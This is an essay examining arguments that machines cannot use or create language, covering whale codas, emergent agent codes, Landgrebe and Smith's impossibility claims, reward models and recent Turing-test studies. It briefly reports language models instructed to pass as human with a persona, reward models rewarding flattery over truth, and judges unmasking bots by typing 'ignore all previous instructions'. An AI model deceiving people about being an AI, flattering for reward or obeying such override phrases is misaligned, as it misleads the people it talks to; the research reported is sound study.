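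Marine biologists had attacked the team's earlier paper on these "vowels". In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Luke Rendell called the vowel comparison "completely nonsense" and suspected a recording artefact, while Stephanie King thought the differences might reflect how alert a whale was. The newer study's regularities make a recording artefact less likely, because a microphone would not normally produce I-codas of two distinct lengths, but alertness could still explain some of the regularities. Gašper Beguš, who led the research, acknowledged in Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language* that nobody knows whether the vowels carry meaning.

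Nobody has found another living species with an open-ended system for combining meanings. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, argue that language emerged when several abilities with separate evolutionary histories came together. Other species may have some or even all of these abilities, but perhaps only humans have the combination. Neanderthals may also have had language, since parts of it probably go back hundreds of thousands of years and they were alive until a few tens of thousands of years ago. If they did, we are the only species with language today because they died out.

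### From animals to machines

If language evolved only once, its rarity is poor evidence that it is hard to engineer. Natural selection can't plan ahead, so the abilities that language needs had to arise for other reasons, or be useful at each stage, and all end up in the same species. An engineer can deliberately combine them in one machine. Suppose language needs five abilities, and each arises independently in one lineage in twenty. All five would then occur together in one lineage in $20^5$, or 3.2 million. These numbers are invented, and real abilities aren't independent, but they show how a combination can be rare even when each part is fairly common.

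Arnon and colleagues describe an experiment with baboons that shows how much can depend on one missing part, in this case a reason to copy. Baboons don't naturally hand down systems of signals. Researchers rewarded them for copying random visual patterns, then gave each baboon's attempts to another baboon to copy. Over successive rounds the patterns became systematic, though they weren't a language.

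Recursion is an even clearer example. If Hauser and his co-authors are right, it is the one part of language that no other animal has, yet it is among the easiest to program. A few lines of code can repeatedly put "Mary thinks that" in front of a sentence until the computer runs out of memory. Conversely, many animals can cross rough ground, but engineers struggled for decades to build robots that could.

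Chimpanzees are clever in many ways but don't talk, which suggests that being clever in other ways isn't enough to produce language. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect a chess computer to develop language by playing chess. But developers train language models on language itself, so these models don't have to develop it as a by-product of other abilities.

### Did machines only borrow language?

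A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that language models learnt from text that people wrote, whereas humans created language when there was none to copy. On this view, only humans can create a language, and a chatbot's fluency is no evidence that machines can do so.

This is the best reply available to the sceptic, and its factual part is true. It doesn't rescue the argument from language, though, because general AI only has to use language. Nearly everyone who has ever lived learnt a language that already existed, and Arnon and colleagues note that no infant develops a fully structured one in isolation. (Children do manage with far less data than models, which is a separate argument.)

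Whether machines could create a language is still worth asking, and Nicaragua provides a human case for comparison. Deaf children who can't hear speech and have never been exposed to a sign language often invent gestures, called homesign, to use at home. In the mid-1980s, a group of Nicaraguan homesigners came together for the first time and began to develop a common language. Younger children then joined and learnt from them.

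Linguists could therefore see which features appeared at which stage. Even on their own, homesigners in Nicaragua, China, Turkey and the United States put gestures in a consistent order, such as "grape eat" rather than "eat grape". A stable shared vocabulary appeared only after the Nicaraguan homesigners met, and other features appeared only with new learners. For example, the first signers typically described a ball bouncing down a hill with a single movement that showed both the bouncing and the descent. Later signers tended to use a separate sign for each, which they could recombine to describe other events.

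So these children had no full language to copy, and they made one anyway, but it took a community and more than one generation of learners. Laboratory experiments in which each participant learns from the last one's output produce a similar drift towards structure. Even a weak preference is enough. Suppose a learner has a 5 per cent chance of turning an unstructured language into a structured one, and a 1 per cent chance of doing the reverse. The long-run share of structured languages is

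$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.01}\approx 0.83$$

although every learner has at least a 95 per cent chance of leaving things as they were.

Artificial agents can invent codes without any human text. Typically, one neural network sees an object and sends symbols, meaningless at first, to another network that has to identify the object's properties. Training rewards both when the answer is right. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues reported that most codes invented in such a game worked almost perfectly but weren't compositional. The game had 64 objects, which varied across four shapes, four colours and four styles. Twelve reusable symbols, one for each shape, colour and style, could describe them all, but networks with plenty of symbols can give each object its own. The codes became more like human language when the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory.

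In a more recent experiment, Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues had language models learn and use small artificial languages, then pass them on to other models. The languages became easier to learn, as they do with people, but their vocabulary sometimes degenerated in ways that human languages don't. The models had already learnt from human text, so the experiment can't show whether machines could have developed language without it.

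Such codes are far simpler than what the Nicaraguan children made, but the agents also had far less to talk about. A fairer comparison would place agents that had never seen human text in a varied world, with many reasons to cooperate and a steady supply of newcomers who had to learn the code from a few examples. If the newcomers could then understand combinations that no agent had used before, the code the machines had created would deserve to be called a language.

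## Has anyone proved that a computer cannot hold a human conversation?

No one has proved this, although sceptics have twice published arguments that they presented as close to a proof, one about translation in 1960 and one about conversation in 2019. The rarity of language among animals is no reason to think a machine couldn't use it, but a real proof would settle the matter by ruling out every machine at once.

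### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation, made the argument about translation in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). He imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator usually has to choose between two different words. People choose the playpen without noticing, because they know that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

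The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that one could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know about boxes and pens. When colleagues proposed giving the machine this knowledge, he said that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts, since anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

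Bar-Hillel acknowledged that people infer those facts instead of storing them all, and he could envisage a machine that did the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for one. His "demonstration" therefore shows only that nobody had yet had a good enough idea. That was a fair reason for pessimism in 1960, but it doesn't justify the word "imaginable". Two years later he was more pessimistic, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

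In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators rate human and machine translations for 15 language pairs, using many texts chosen for their difficulty. Human translations reached the top group for only six of the 15 pairs. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google.

This doesn't show that machines beat the best human translators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) calls rating translations highly subjective and reports low agreement between raters. Kocmi and colleagues found that leading systems still struggle with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. WMT (2025), the conference that runs the competition, described general translation between well-resourced languages as nearly human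 in quality, but said that translating legal, financial and scientific texts was far from solved.

Bar-Hillel recommended that a person correct the machine's output, and that is still good advice for a contract. But the standard of comparison has changed. According to WMT (2026), any reference translations in the 2026 competition are machine output that people have edited or software has selected.

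Language models use the surrounding words to interpret a word, much as Weaver suggested. They have learned a great deal about boxes and pens from their training text, even though nobody wrote the universal encyclopedia.

### From translation to conversation

Landgrebe and Smith knew in 2019 that neural networks had greatly improved machine translation. They thought that conversation was a different matter. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* sets out their argument in four steps:

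1. There can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue.
2. Therefore no computer program can implement such a model.
3. General AI must be able to emulate human dialogue.
4. Therefore there can be no general AI.

They set a high standard for emulation. The conversation can be of any length, and the person mustn't have to make allowances for talking to a machine. It must also take place aloud, with the machine able to see the other speaker, because many remarks depend on gestures and facial expressions. (This seems too strict as a requirement for general AI. Blind people converse perfectly well, and a great deal of intellectual work happens by email.)

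The step from 1 to 2 depends on what "model" means. If it means a theory that somebody has written down, step 1 may be true, since nobody has a theory that predicts what people will say, but step 2 rules out only programs based on such a theory. If it means any mathematical function that takes the conversation so far and produces a suitable reply, step 2 rules out every program that could converse, but step 1 becomes the claim that no program can converse, which is what Landgrebe and Smith set out to prove.

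They were aware that neural networks complicate the matter. They say that an optimisation algorithm creates a network's equations, with people only setting constraints, and that people often can't understand how the equations solve the problem. So they needed further reasons why training could never find a suitable function, and they gave three, which they called "insurmountable hurdles":

- Dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
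- Dialogue varies so much that nobody could collect enough data to train a machine.
- Much of what people mean is implicit, so a machine can't learn it from their words alone.

### The Markov property

The claim that dialogue fits no known type of model rests largely on the Markov property. A process has this property if what happens next depends only on its present state, and not on how it got there:

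$$P(X_{n+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)=P(X_{n+1}\mid X_n)$$

In snakes and ladders, your chance of landing on square 40 depends on the square you are on now, not on how you got there.

A process has the Markov property if the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Conversations don't have this property if the present state is just the last remark. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that makes sense only in light of the third. It reminds Jack of an experience she doesn't know about, and his answer surprises her, although to him it follows naturally. Landgrebe and Smith infer that nobody can formalise how one remark relates to those before it.

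But many processes that lack the Markov property are easy to model. Suppose a dealer turns over cards from a shuffled pack of 52, and three of the first 20 are aces. A player who remembers all the cards knows that one ace remains among the other 32, so the chance that the next card is an ace is 1/32. A player who remembers only the last card, a seven, would put the chance at 4/51, about two and a half times as high.

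A language model bases each new word's probability on all the text so far, up to a limit called the context window, which in current models can be longer than most novels. A remark from early in a conversation is therefore still available later. Landgrebe and Smith describe GPT-2 as predicting each symbol from the symbols before it. Yet they class neural networks with older statistical methods, such as those used for share prices, and conclude that the networks need the same assumptions. One of these is that each change is independent of the past, which language models don't assume.

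They also call utterances erratic, like the decay of a radioactive atom, but this comparison weakens their argument. Although physicists can't predict when a particular atom will decay, they can predict very accurately what fraction of a large number will decay in a given time, and the same paper lists radioactive decay among the things that equations describe well. Similarly, a language model can't predict which words a person will choose, but it can give probabilities for what might come next.

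People don't need to predict each other to talk. Mary didn't foresee Jack's answer either. She only had to find something sensible to say next, and she had many options.

### Enough data, and the right data

The claim about data resembles Descartes's reason for thinking that no machine could talk, but it concerns training examples rather than mechanical parts. There are far more possible conversations than anyone could record. This would settle the question if a machine could only repeat replies it had already seen. Landgrebe and Smith described the chatbots of 2019 in almost those terms, saying that they copied whatever had followed similar words in the training data.

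However, systems can do well on text that wasn't in their training data. Kocmi and colleagues tested translation on recent texts, such as news articles from February 2025, to reduce the chance that systems had been trained on them. A system that could only repeat stored translations would have failed.

A narrower version of the objection is better. Landgrebe and Smith say that a trained network gives bad results on data unlike its training data. This does happen, and it may be one reason translation systems have trouble with non-standard writing. But the problem shrinks as the training data becomes more varied, because fewer things are unlike it.

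Implicit meaning is harder for a machine to learn. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* cites the linguist Jef Verschueren, who tried to spell out everything that the question "Go anywhere today?" leaves unsaid and hadn't finished after 15 lines. The listener works most of this out silently, so no recording contains it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that training data can never contain an essential link between one remark and the next.

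But the reply often shows how the listener understood the remark. Suppose someone in a café points at an empty chair and asks, "Is anyone using this?" A common reply is "Go ahead", which makes sense only if the question was a request to take the chair. A model that missed the request would predict such replies badly, just as it would if it missed the joke about the drunk actor. People can't observe each other's thoughts either, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that speakers learn how others have understood them only indirectly, through replies and expressions.

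People in conversation get more clues than a written transcript contains. A flat tone of voice can turn "great idea" into an insult. This is a good argument for training machines on sound and video as well as text, which developers now do, but it doesn't show that a computer cannot hold a human conversation.

### What Landgrebe and Smith expected of chatbots

Landgrebe and Smith also said what was wrong with the chatbots of 2019 and why familiar remedies wouldn't work. This makes their argument easier to check than most. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* makes four claims of this kind:

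- Chatbots give bland replies and become less coherent as a conversation goes on.
- Reinforcement learning can't help, because nobody can define a meaningful reward for conversation.
- Far more data wouldn't help.
- GPT-2 had answered only 4.1 per cent of questions correctly in a test.

**Blandness and incoherence.** Both faults were real. "I don't know" is a tolerable answer to almost anything, so it appears often in the training data. Suppose that after some question it has a probability of 0.1, while each of 45 more specific answers has a probability of 0.02. A program that always chooses the most likely reply will say "I don't know", although people give a specific answer nine times out of ten. One remedy is to choose replies in proportion to their probabilities. Another is to use more of the conversation, which makes some specific answers much more likely than others.

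Using the whole conversation also helps a model stay coherent, since it can't be consistent with a remark it can no longer access. Models still sometimes lose track of the conversation, but judges in recent Turing tests have often mistaken them for people.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Go suits this method because a computer can work out who is winning. Landgrebe and Smith objected that conversation has no equivalent of winning that a machine can score automatically and consistently. Microsoft measured its chatbot XiaoIce by the number of turns per session, but Landgrebe and Smith reasonably doubted that the longest conversations are the best.

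But people can recognise a good reply without being able to define one, and this is enough. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They then train another neural network, called a reward model, to give each reply a score $r$ that accounts for these choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

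If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. The training penalty works as it does for next words, so it is about 0.20 if the person preferred A. If the person preferred B, the penalty is about 1.70, and training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The reward model can then score any number of new replies without human help, which provides the automatic scoring that Landgrebe and Smith said was missing. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already used the method in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons. A paper by Uhlig and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* notes that engineers now use the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to adapt general models to particular tasks.

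Landgrebe and Smith were right to worry about the quality of such scores. A reward model learns what people prefer, and people may prefer a flattering reply to a true one. Automatic scores for translation, many of which also come from networks trained on human ratings, have a similar weakness. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores for all but one pair of languages in the 2025 competition, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges put it considerably lower than the top systems.

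GPT-2's score of 4.1 per cent was poor, but it measured only one early model's knowledge of facts. A typical question was which US state has the largest land area, and free chatbots can now give the correct answer, Alaska. The models behind these chatbots began with the same kind of training as GPT-2, but with larger networks and much more text.

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith said that machines wouldn't learn to speak as people do even with orders of magnitude more data than Google Translate had. In 2024, they said that ChatGPT can respond to a very large range of things because it was trained on an enormous amount of data. These statements are consistent only if ChatGPT falls well short of speaking as people do, which they think it does.

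### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a broader argument about the brain as a whole. They say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. They conclude that general AI is impossible because the system is complex and nobody can make such models of complex systems. They think the same reasoning rules out a machine with the general abilities of a crow.

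They use "complex system" to mean a system with seven features, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). The system's parts and boundaries change over time. Its parts are of different kinds and interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Energy from outside stops it settling down, and its surroundings keep altering it. Averages over its possible states don't reveal its future course. It is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. Weather is chaotic, which is why nobody can say whether it will rain on your street at three o'clock a month from now.

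The computer scientist William Rapaport, a university colleague of Smith's, objected that this isn't a proof. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he contrasts it with the best-known proof that computers can't do something, Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program. Someone could then write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what the first predicts. If the prediction is that the second program will stop, it runs for ever, and if the prediction is that it will run for ever, it stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so the first program can't exist.

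Landgrebe and Smith cite Turing's result as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Rapaport points out that they offer no comparable proof about intelligence. At most, they show that no known mathematics is sufficient. To argue that none ever will be, they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say thought the necessary advance impossible. In the University at Buffalo announcement of the book, Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. He may be right, but Rapaport says our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, which their descendants went on to invent.

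Rapaport also argues that an approximation would be enough. People vary in intelligence, and a general AI only has to fall within the human range. People also miss puns and say the wrong thing in emergencies. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never demanded perfection. They claimed that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence even roughly, whether that of a person or of a parrot solving a new problem. This is a fair correction, but it makes their claim easier to refute, because even a rough success would count against it.

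Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, had more sympathy for the book and called it formidable. He granted, for the sake of argument, that some complex systems are impossible to model accurately enough, but he still thought the book's conclusion didn't follow.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's reasons is that anything a computer runs is a "logic system", a predictable device that follows strict rules, and so can only model other logic systems. Simon replies that a model needn't share the nature of the thing it models. For example, a computer can simulate a hurricane without getting wet. Strict rules also don't guarantee that anyone can predict a program's behaviour without running it. Consider a program that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 1 minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. A small difference between two starting numbers roughly doubles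 at each step, on average. Two runs that start a millionth apart will therefore usually look unrelated after about 20 steps, because $2^{20}$ is about a million.

Simon also distinguishes copying a particular brain from producing intelligence of the same general kind. A simulation can produce a realistic hurricane even if it's impossible to predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit. He also gives the example of the drum machines used on hip-hop records in the 1980s, which made music even though they couldn't reproduce all the subtleties of a human drummer's timing. Likewise, an artificial conversationalist needn't say what any particular person would have said.

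Simon adds that this shows only that Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out intelligent computers, not that computers can be intelligent.

### Building without a theory

The premise that engineers must first have a predictive theory of what they build is the weakest part of the argument. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe and Smith came close to conceding the point in their 2024 replies. They said that engineers need some way of testing a machine, which needn't be mathematical, and gave the example of car and aircraft tyres, whose braking friction has no mathematical model. Developers train language models in a similar way, measuring how well a model does and adjusting it without a theory of conversation.

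However, without a theory, developers mostly have to test a chatbot to find out when it will fail, whereas engineers with a good theory of a bridge can calculate the load at which it will fail. If a chatbot gets through 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without a serious mistake, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that it makes such mistakes in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000 (because $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05). If it holds a million conversations a day, it could still make a thousand serious mistakes daily. Tests on ordinary conversations are also little help in predicting how it will respond to unusual ones.

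Landgrebe and Smith have a good argument that nobody can guarantee how a conversational machine will behave. This matters to anyone who plans to rely on one, though nobody can guarantee what a human employee will say either. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prevent anyone from building such a machine.

### After ChatGPT

In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In their replies, Landgrebe and Smith denied that ChatGPT had changed anything. They called it narrow AI because it could respond only to prompts related to its training material, whereas general AI must cope with new situations. They also said that it understood neither the prompts nor its own replies, because it knew nothing and merely computed a likely sequence of symbols. The book's second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core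 argument.

They now use "narrow" much more broadly than they did in 2019, when it meant systems that work in highly restricted settings, such as booking a haircut. A system that will discuss haircuts, tax law and Schopenhauer in one conversation isn't narrow in that sense. They now call a system narrow if everything it does stays within the range of its training data, however large that is. It's hard to say what would count as outside this range, but language models have since helped to prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and the training data can't have contained the proofs.

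ChatGPT may understand nothing, but that wouldn't support the 2019 argument, which was about behaviour. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* expressly sets aside whether machines can be conscious. It also claims to go further than John Searle, who had argued that a machine could produce the right replies without understanding them. Landgrebe and Smith denied that a machine could produce the right replies at all. If they now say that a machine produces good replies without understanding them, they have adopted Searle's position and given up their reason for thinking general AI impossible.

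Landgrebe and Smith haven't completely given up the claim about behaviour. In 2024 they maintained that chatbots only react to what people type and can't sustain a conversation that meets anyone's more demanding psychological needs. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland agrees. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), he repeats their example of a pause in conversation, which can mean something different at a memorial dinner than at a cocktail party, or may just mean that somebody is checking a phone. He concludes that there will never be a complete AI language system. According to Landgrebe and Smith, a machine would need a lifetime of human experience to interpret a pause, and would also need to want something from the conversation. Experiments could test whether it needs either, since people can judge whether a machine has spoken too soon.

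## Can language models now converse as people do?

Language models can converse as people do in short text conversations, at least when their instructions give them a convincing character to play. In recent versions of Turing's imitation game, judges have picked out the human no more often than chance, and considerably less often than chance against one model. Machines are easier to recognise when they speak aloud, and the published tests provide little evidence about conversations lasting many hours.

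### Turing's game with real players

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), and released their first results in March 2025. Each judge held two text conversations at once on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine. Both tried to convince the judge that they were human, and after five minutes the judge had to decide which was the person.

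The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns judging and being the human in someone else's game. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

They tested two language models that were fairly new at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. For comparison, they added an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. All the programs delayed their replies, with longer delays for longer messages, so that speed wouldn't give them away.

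The language models got one of two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied facts that the human players would know, such as recent news and how much the study paid. The persona set also told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

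The table gives the win rates, which are the percentages of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

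A judge who couldn't tell the machine from the person would choose the machine half the time, so a machine passes if judges choose it at least 50 per cent of the time. Each time they do, they reject a real person who was also trying to seem human. Judges were right 27 per cent of the time when GPT-4.5 used its persona, far below the 70 per cent maximum Turing predicted.

A rate of 50 per cent could also mean that the judges weren't trying, so the researchers included ELIZA as a check. The judges usually identified ELIZA as the machine, which suggests that most of them were paying attention. But they took it for the human 23 per cent of the time, which is high for such a crude program. Some of those judges said that an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic.

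The 73 per cent is odd in a different way, because anyone who had known about it could have reversed every verdict and been right nearly three times in four. GPT-4.5 was therefore not really indistinguishable from people. The judges could see a difference, but usually took the model for the human. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this, and reply that real people also vary in how human they seem, so if two people played against each other, one might regularly win too. That seems right, but it means that a high score measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a person, which isn't quite the same as talking like one.

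### Why the persona mattered

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost nearly two games in three, even though the researchers had explained the game and told it to win. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. A sceptic could go further and argue that the researchers supplied the understanding of people and the model only followed their instructions.

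Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail by admitting to being an AI. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the basic instructions already dealt with that problem. A better answer is that the persona described a character without scripting its replies, so the model still had to work out what an introverted young person would say when a stranger asked about work, the weather or being in love.

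Surface style helped the machines seem human. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often based their verdicts on how the other party wrote, including typing errors. They also took not knowing something as a sign of being human, and it was one of the more reliable signs. Turing imagined an interrogator asking about chess and arithmetic, but answering every such question correctly would now suggest a machine.

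A Finnish experiment removed most of the researchers' contribution to the model's performance. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and asked it to write its own instructions. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. They had predicted that the model would fail, because Finnish makes up much less of the training text than English does and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language.

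It passed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers summarise such results with an identification ratio:

$$\text{IR}=\frac{\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}+\text{undecided}}=\frac{17-16}{36}\approx 0.03$$

The ratio would be 1 if every judge were right and 0 if they were guessing. With so few judges, the margin of error runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges who always reached a decision would be right about two times in three, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine. It does weaken the objection that a model needs an expert on human behaviour to write its part.

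Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a person, but when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

### Harder tests

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new players. The extra time did not help the judges. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of its games. LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

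The median judge in the Finnish games asked only five questions, and each judge was also answering someone else's, so the games were a less demanding test than their length of 30 to 100 minutes suggests. Both experiments involved far less conversation than two people might have in an evening.

The judges were also ordinary people with no training and little reason to try hard. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, gave players a short quiz to weed out the inattentive, and doubled the pay of both the judge and the human witness if the judge was right. These judges caught the machine in 27 of 29 games when it had no persona and in 22 of 31 when it had one. In a less strict version, with a single two-minute chat and no bonus, different judges caught the machine with the persona in only 18 of 41 games.

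This study tested Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, roughly a four-hundredth as many as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used. Surprisingly, 9 of 31 paid judges preferred it to a person. Rahimov and colleagues also describe a study by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time, but that model is also old now. These results show that the set-up of the test matters a great deal, but not whether strict judges would catch a current model, because none of these studies combined strict judging with a strong model and a good persona.

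Rahimov and colleagues also object that in the San Diego experiments the same people both judged and played the human, over eight rounds. This may have confused them, and a judge who had caught one machine might then look for the same signs in a quite different one. They think any win rate above 50 per cent shows that something went wrong with the experiment, but that claim is too strong if people differ in how human they seem.

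Jones and Bergen found no sign that knowing about language models, or using chatbots often, made people better judges. Some tactics were associated with more accurate judgments, notably typing nonsense or telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, but few people tried them. An expert would presumably start with these tactics. They would be a reasonable way to identify a machine, but it would be strange to use them to test whether it can hold a conversation, since most people would also respond badly to random letters.

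### What the judges missed

When a judge can't tell a machine's words from a person's, either nothing in the text separates them or the judge misses something that does. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these two cases in *Beyond pass or fail*. They use "encoding" for the information in a text about who or what wrote it, and "readout" for a judge's success in extracting that information.

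Researchers had people and language models read short stories about social situations and answer a question about each in writing. They kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the author by a mistake. Then 3,824 people each saw one story with two answers, one from a human and one from a model, and judged once which was which. The test involved no live conversation, and nobody had told the models to imitate a person. About half the judges saw answers from GPT-4 and half saw answers from GPT-5.

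The researchers measured readout with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which expresses how well a judge can separate two things regardless of any habit of favouring the first or second option:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is how often judges say "the first one" when that is correct, $F$ is how often they say it when it is wrong, and $z$ converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Pure guessing gives a d′ of 0. Judges who said "the first one" 60 per cent of the time when it was correct and 50 per cent when it was wrong would have a d′ of about 0.25.

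People who had to pick the human answer scored 0.27 against GPT-5, barely better than guessing. Those who had to pick the AI answer scored 0.77, equivalent to being right about 65 per cent of the time. This gap is curious, because identifying one answer identifies the other. Against GPT-4, people scored 1.10 when picking the human answer and 1.36 when picking the AI answer, so the newer model was much harder to spot.

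A simple statistical classifier could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy, using 12 features such as length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. Its accuracy with GPT-4 was 98.3 per cent. GPT-5 was also a good judge, with a d′ of just over 2 on both tasks. People's trouble with GPT-5 therefore seems to have come mostly from failing to use information that was present in the answers.

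The comparison is a little unfair to people. The classifier was trained on answers labelled by author, whereas each person made one judgement with no practice. People also seem to have relied on length, which was an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, and judges still gave weight to length when GPT-5's answers were no longer long-winded. People who often used chatbots were better at identifying the AI and more likely to consider punctuation and typing errors.

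Live conversations contain similar traces. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, identified the human conversation 89 per cent of the time. The original human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 76 per cent, but their scores fell to 59 and 58 per cent when the machine in the transcript had a persona, which had also fooled people.

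GPTZero had no such trouble with personas, but it was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised in every game. ELIZA converses very badly, so GPTZero evidently doesn't measure the quality of conversation. Similarly, the classifier that identified GPT-5 by its commas was detecting its style. A foreigner can have a noticeable accent in every sentence and still converse perfectly well. To show that machines can't converse, a sceptic needs evidence that they misunderstand, which a detectable style doesn't provide.

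### The drunk actor and other stories

The Freethink essay predicted that irony would cause such misunderstandings, with a machine taking "peak professionalism and wit" as praise for the drunk actor.

Zhao and colleagues took their stories from Strange Stories, a psychological test that covers irony, deception, persuasion and misunderstanding. The reader has to explain in writing what a character means, thinks or is trying to do. The theatre joke would fit easily into the test, followed by a question about why the speaker said it.

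GPT-5 gave 120 answers to eight of these stories, and all of them got full marks. In the earlier round, GPT-4 got full marks for 119 of 120 answers, and people did for 295 of 400, or 74 per cent. The essay's claim has therefore failed as a prediction about what a machine would say.

A perfect score on this test is limited evidence. The test is decades old, so the stories, or discussions of them, may have been in the models' training data. Eight stories is also a small sample, and explaining a joke on request is easier than noticing one that nobody has pointed out. The Turing tests help address this last concern. In half of the San Diego games, judges probed social and emotional qualities such as opinions, feelings and humour, so a machine that regularly missed jokes should have lost more often than GPT-4.5 did.

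A tougher test of irony would put the same words in a sincere setting. If the lead actor gives the performance of a lifetime, "peak professionalism and wit" is a compliment, and a program that had only learnt to treat lavish praise as sarcasm would misread it. Strachan and colleagues tested both ironic and sincere remarks in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), and GPT-4 did better than people. It did badly at recognising when someone had unknowingly said something hurtful. Further tests suggested that it could infer what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to a conclusion.

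Another common complaint is that machine-written fiction is incoherent. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained in postgraduate creative-writing programmes. The models and the writers produced passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages without knowing their source.

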